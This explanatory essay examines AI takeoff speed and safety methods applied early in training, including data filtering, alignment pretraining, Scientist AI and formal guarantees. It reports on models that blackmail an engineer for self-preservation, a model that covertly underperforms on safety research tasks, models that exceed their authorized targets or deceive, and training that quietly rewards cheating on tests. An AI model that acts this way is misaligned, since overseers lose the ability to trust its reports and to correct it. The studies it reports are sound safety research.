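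A new design is therefore worth the risk mainly if developers can understand it much better than the old one, or if the old one has a fault they can't remove. They could reduce the risk by building a weak version first and testing it as they made it larger. This would give the new design its own track record, but it takes time, so it suits a slow takeoff better.

### The argument for starting sooner

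If slow takeoffs are safer, it may seem obvious that developers should delay general AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued almost the opposite in 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He thought the safest combination was for general AI to arrive soon and takeoff to be slow. The argument runs as follows:

1. A slow takeoff is safer, because developers can study powerful AIs and society can adapt to them.
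2. Waiting makes a fast takeoff more likely, because spare computing power builds up and a new AI can use it all at once.
3. Coordination is easier now, while only a few companies lead the field.
4. A month of safety work with powerful AI is worth more than a month without it.

Developers should therefore accept less time before general AI in return for more time during takeoff.

If developers stopped increasing the size of their largest training runs for a year but kept buying chips as before, recent growth rates suggest they could then make the next run roughly five times as large. Based on the comparison within the Llama families, that would add about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models have recently gained that much in less than six months, so the pause would still delay progress by more than six months if algorithms didn't improve in the meantime. If researchers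 kept improving them, developers could make up most of the lost progress soon after the pause ended. The gains would also come in one jump, which is when safety measures are most likely to fail.

Critics reply that companies can choose to develop AI faster, but whether takeoff is then slow depends mostly on the technology. Moving fast also attracts investors and rivals, so it may increase the supply of chips and the number of companies that have to coordinate. And if alignment turns out to need decades of theoretical work, developing AI faster leaves less time for it.

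The argument's most convincing claim is that safety work is more valuable with powerful AI, since researchers can't study many faults until an AI is capable enough to have them. But this is also a reason to slow down once such AI exists, as Bostrom recommends. A company that started early to get a slow takeoff, and then let its AIs speed up research as much as they could, would lose the time it had hoped to gain.

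## Methods that build safety in from the start of training

Early safety work is most valuable if its effects last as an AI becomes more capable. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence yet, but researchers can test whether what a model learns in pretraining lasts through the rest of its training. If it doesn't, it is unlikely to last through a takeoff.

Most of the experiments change a model's training data. Some researchers instead propose building an AI that has no goals, or proving mathematically that an AI will stay within certain limits.

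### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can delete documents about a dangerous subject before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this with text related to biological weapons. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two words from a list, about 8% of the total. A less strict filter used a small model to check some of those documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

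The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary one on questions about the removed subject, and about as well on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens about that subject. After 10,000 steps, the models were still substantially resistant to learning it. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

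This protection is modest in absolute terms, since 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the original training text. But good text on a dangerous subject may be hard to get. The documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost their makers over $200,000. A filtered model can still use facts it finds with a search tool, so filtering works best alongside other safeguards.

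The Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a far more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept about five sixths of its improvement over it.

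This is probably because hacking depends less on particular facts than the biology questions did. A model that understands programs well enough to repair them can often work out how they fail. CTC Sentinel (2026) similarly argues that a system that can reason like a chemist with a doctorate will understand explosives. If so, models will be able to work out more of what developers filtered out as they get better at reasoning, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to last through takeoff.

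Moonshot later published the model's parameters, so it can't withdraw the model if the filter proves too weak. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

### Adding examples of good conduct

Filtering is also less reliable against bad behavior than against dangerous knowledge. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text and gave them all ordinary safety training. They then trained the models further on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this last step.

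| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten to explain its dangers | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags on harmful text | 8.4% |

Removing harmful text from the training data made the model slightly less safe, perhaps because it had never learned to recognize a harmful request. Explaining what was wrong with such text helped a lot. Timing also mattered, since about 30% of harmful requests succeeded when Maini and colleagues introduced the warning tags only after pretraining.

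These experiments are about obeying bad requests. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied what a model does when it has its own reason to misbehave, such as to avoid being shut down. The researchers suspected that models learn from science fiction and AI safety research to expect AIs to behave badly. To test this, they pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each and had them choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations.

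| Pretraining text | Bad choices after pretraining |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Ordinary text, plus stories and articles about AIs behaving badly | 51% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Ordinary text, plus stories and articles about AIs behaving well | 9% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the text. They described situations like those in the questions, which might have made the test too easy, but the good examples also cut bad choices from 40% to 6% on questions that had no matching documents. After both models had the same further training and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with good examples had an average score up to four percentage points lower on tests of general ability.

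Tice and colleagues found that developers could get most of this benefit by adding the documents in the last 1% of pretraining. If that were generally true, developers could add safety to an existing model without paying to pretrain it again.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found a larger advantage in starting early. The researchers took about 10% of the pretraining documents and inserted short comments in which an AI assistant judged the passage by a written set of values. They trained one model on these comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only near the end. They then gave both models moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. In one, an AI discovers that the trial of a life-saving drug used invented results, and must either report this or hide it so that patients keep the drug.

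The model trained on the comments early chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one trained on them late. For a smaller pair of models, trained on a fifth as much text, the difference was only about four points. The benefit of starting early may grow with scale, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. However, the model trained on the comments late was at least as good at refusing harmful requests.

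The two studies are compatible if late examples are enough to teach a model how to answer familiar kinds of questions, but early examples do more to shape its choices in unfamiliar situations. A superintelligence would face many situations that nobody anticipated, so Minder's result matters more for takeoff. However, that result comes from models with at most 3 billion parameters, and neither study tested reinforcement learning.

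### Whether the effects survive later training

Reinforcement learning can reward bad behavior by accident, so it might undo early safety training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One version trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

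The documents about good AIs still helped on the original multiple-choice questions, but less than before. In realistic conversations, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs behaved about equally well, and often better than the model trained on neither. Both sets of documents may just have made the models more aware of the issue. When the three models worked as agents, they did not differ significantly on average.

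In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had more success by training a model on documents about the principles the company wants its models to follow and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In a test where an AI could protect itself by blackmailing an engineer, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They report that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

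The two companies used different documents, but differences in their later training probably matter too. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Anthropic combines its documents with further training in good behavior. Anthropic found that fine-tuning for good behavior worked better after a model had been trained on documents explaining that behavior, whether the fine-tuning used 1,250 examples or 80,000. Early training may therefore be better at strengthening later safety training than at replacing it.

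In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how easily later training can undo earlier alignment training. Their models, the largest with about 110 billion parameters, assigned crews to trading voyages. The researchers trained one group of models on 190 million tokens about a charter with rules for sharing the work fairly. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show whether to follow the charter or minimize cost.

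When the charter and the price later favored different crews, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning, including 164 examples (2% of the total) in which the right answer was to choose the cheapest crew even though this broke the charter. After this, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter about as often when asked, so a developer who only talked to the model would have missed the change.

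Companies would not include such examples on purpose, but they might easily include them by accident. If 2% of programming tasks have tests that a model can pass by cheating, training will reward cheating on those tasks. The result also suggests that developers may be able to correct bad early aims later, as long as the AI is not yet capable enough to resist correction. A model that had read about maximizing profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and the same number of examples favoring the charter reduced this to 46%.

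Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the early training even without conflicting examples. In one model that answered without reasoning first, early training on text about the charter raised the rate at which it followed the charter by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. Some models that did reason first quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

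Developers can reduce such losses by repeating some of the safety examples during later training. Minder and colleagues trained their models further on chemistry lessons, which weakened the models' values and made harmful requests succeed much more often. Mixing in safety examples equal to 5% of the lessons restored most of what was lost. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small simulated learners that had learned rules from people broke those rules almost every time once training rewarded only finishing the task. Learners that kept seeing the earlier examples largely kept the learned behavior.

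Later training can also make good behavior more durable. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to show beneficial traits. Harmful fine-tuning then lowered its score on one alignment test by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a version without reinforcement learning. The comparison can't show whether the beneficial traits caused the smaller drop or whether any large amount of reinforcement learning would have had the same effect.

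In GPT-6 Astra, an unwanted behavior grew late in training. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the model sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. On matched programming tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI described it as improving capabilities. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

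Nobody can tell from one released model whether safer pretraining would have prevented this. It is also unclear whether the model had lost its good values, because the drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. A model can therefore keep its concern about causing harm through training and still behave badly if it is not also honest about acting on that concern.

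The same model had improved in another way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But the improvement may not have carried over to the next version. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Its reported problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

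OpenAI found this out in time because it tested the finished model and was willing to delay it. Developers who build safety in early will still need to test their finished models, because each round of training can remove good behavior or add bad behavior.

### An AI that explains but does not act

Developers would not have to preserve an AI's good aims if it had no aims. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues propose such a system, called Scientist AI. It would be designed to explain the world from observations, whereas an agent acts in the world to achieve something.

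Scientist AI has two main parts. One is a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data and estimates how likely each one is. The other answers questions by working out what each theory implies and weighting the answers by those probabilities. Suppose someone asks whether a change to a power grid would cause a blackout. A theory with a 90% probability implies that it would not, and one with a 10% probability implies that it certainly would. Scientist AI would report a 10% chance of a blackout, whereas a system that used only the most likely theory would report that the change was safe.

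Researchers could use these answers in their work, including on AI safety. Companies could also use Scientist AI as a guardrail on ordinary agents, by having it estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high. The limit would have to be very strict for an agent that takes many actions. If the limit were a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, an agent that took 10,000 independent actions just under it would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster.

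The main objection is that people can turn a predictor into an agent. They can ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, report what happened and ask again. The whole system then pursues the goal, even though the predictor has no goal of its own. Further training has already turned language models from text predictors into agents, and this training can take far less compute than pretraining.

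Defenders of the design can reply that people supply the goal in such an arrangement. Scientist AI itself would have no reason to deceive its operators or resist being switched off, and it could warn them that a plan was dangerous. This is a good reply to the fear that an AI will develop harmful aims by accident, but it would not stop someone with a copy of the system from turning it into an agent. Developers would therefore have to guard the parameters and control who could use the system and what they could ask it.

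A predictor might also affect the world through its answers. If people trust a prediction that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. A system rewarded for accuracy could learn to choose self-fulfilling predictions. Developers could avoid this by training it only on events its answers can't influence, and by having it predict what would happen if nobody saw the answer. They would still need to check that a very capable system had not acquired goals in some other way.

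If agents can run AI research by themselves, a company whose AI only answers questions will probably fall behind its competitors, because its staff must choose and carry out each step. That delay is part of what makes the design safer. Using such an AI as a guardrail on agents is therefore more practical in a fast takeoff, but it would need to understand the consequences of an agent's actions at least as well as the agent did.

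### Mathematical guarantees

The experiments on training data can show that an AI behaved well in the situations researchers tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) asks for a guarantee that covers every situation within stated assumptions. Such a guarantee needs three things:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states exactly what must or must not happen;
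- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

For example, the specification for a warehouse robot might be that it must never be moving when it touches a person. In the world model, the robot travels at 2 meters a second, checks for people every tenth of a second, and needs two seconds and 2 meters to stop, while people approach at no more than 2 meters a second. Between a person coming into range and the robot stopping, the robot can travel 2.2 meters and the person 4.2. A robot that brakes whenever it detects someone within 6.4 meters therefore meets the specification.

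The proof is correct, but the robot is safe only if the assumptions are true. On a wet floor it might need 4 meters to stop. The designers could choose more cautious assumptions, for example that people might run at 10 meters a second. But then the robot would have to brake for anyone within about 23 meters, and it would hardly ever move in a busy warehouse. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that a world model only has to describe what matters for the specification. For a general AI, that could include how people, companies and governments would respond to it.

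AI has made the verifier's work much easier. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No person could have read it all, but *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it as correct the next day. People can therefore rely on a proof without trusting the AI that produced it. If AI can produce proofs this long, it could probably prove many useful facts about software, such as that a program never leaks private data.

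Nobody has defined what it means for an AI not to harm people as precisely as mathematicians have stated the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and fits in a sentence. A ban on causing any death would be too strict for an AI that helps run a hospital, since every treatment carries some risk. It would also be too weak for an AI that could leave everyone alive but powerless. A proof checker would accept a correct proof that an AI meets either specification, because it doesn't check whether the specification is the right one.

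The world model is also harder to get right than the proof, because it has to match reality. Engineers have to measure, for example, how a floor behaves when wet. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that reliable formal models of the physical world remain difficult to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models from experience, in a form that a verifier can analyze, and correct them when they turn out to be wrong. This would save much of the work, but the measured error of a learned model applies only to conditions like those it learned from, and a superintelligence might soon create conditions that nobody had observed.

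Researchers would also have to prove something about the AI itself, whose behavior depends on billions of parameters. One approach is to extract what the model has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program that a computer can verify. The Singapore agenda notes that this works only for some skills. For example, a physicist can write a program that steers a rocket, but she can't write one that recognizes her mother the way she does.

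Guarantees are therefore most realistic for limited systems with clear requirements, such as a robot's brakes or the software that controls what an AI can access. Such guarantees would be useful during a takeoff because they would not depend on the AI's motives. A guarantee for a superintelligence acting freely in the world is much further off. Faster AI research would produce proofs sooner, but people would still have to decide what to prove and check that the assumptions matched reality, and a fast takeoff would leave them little time for either.
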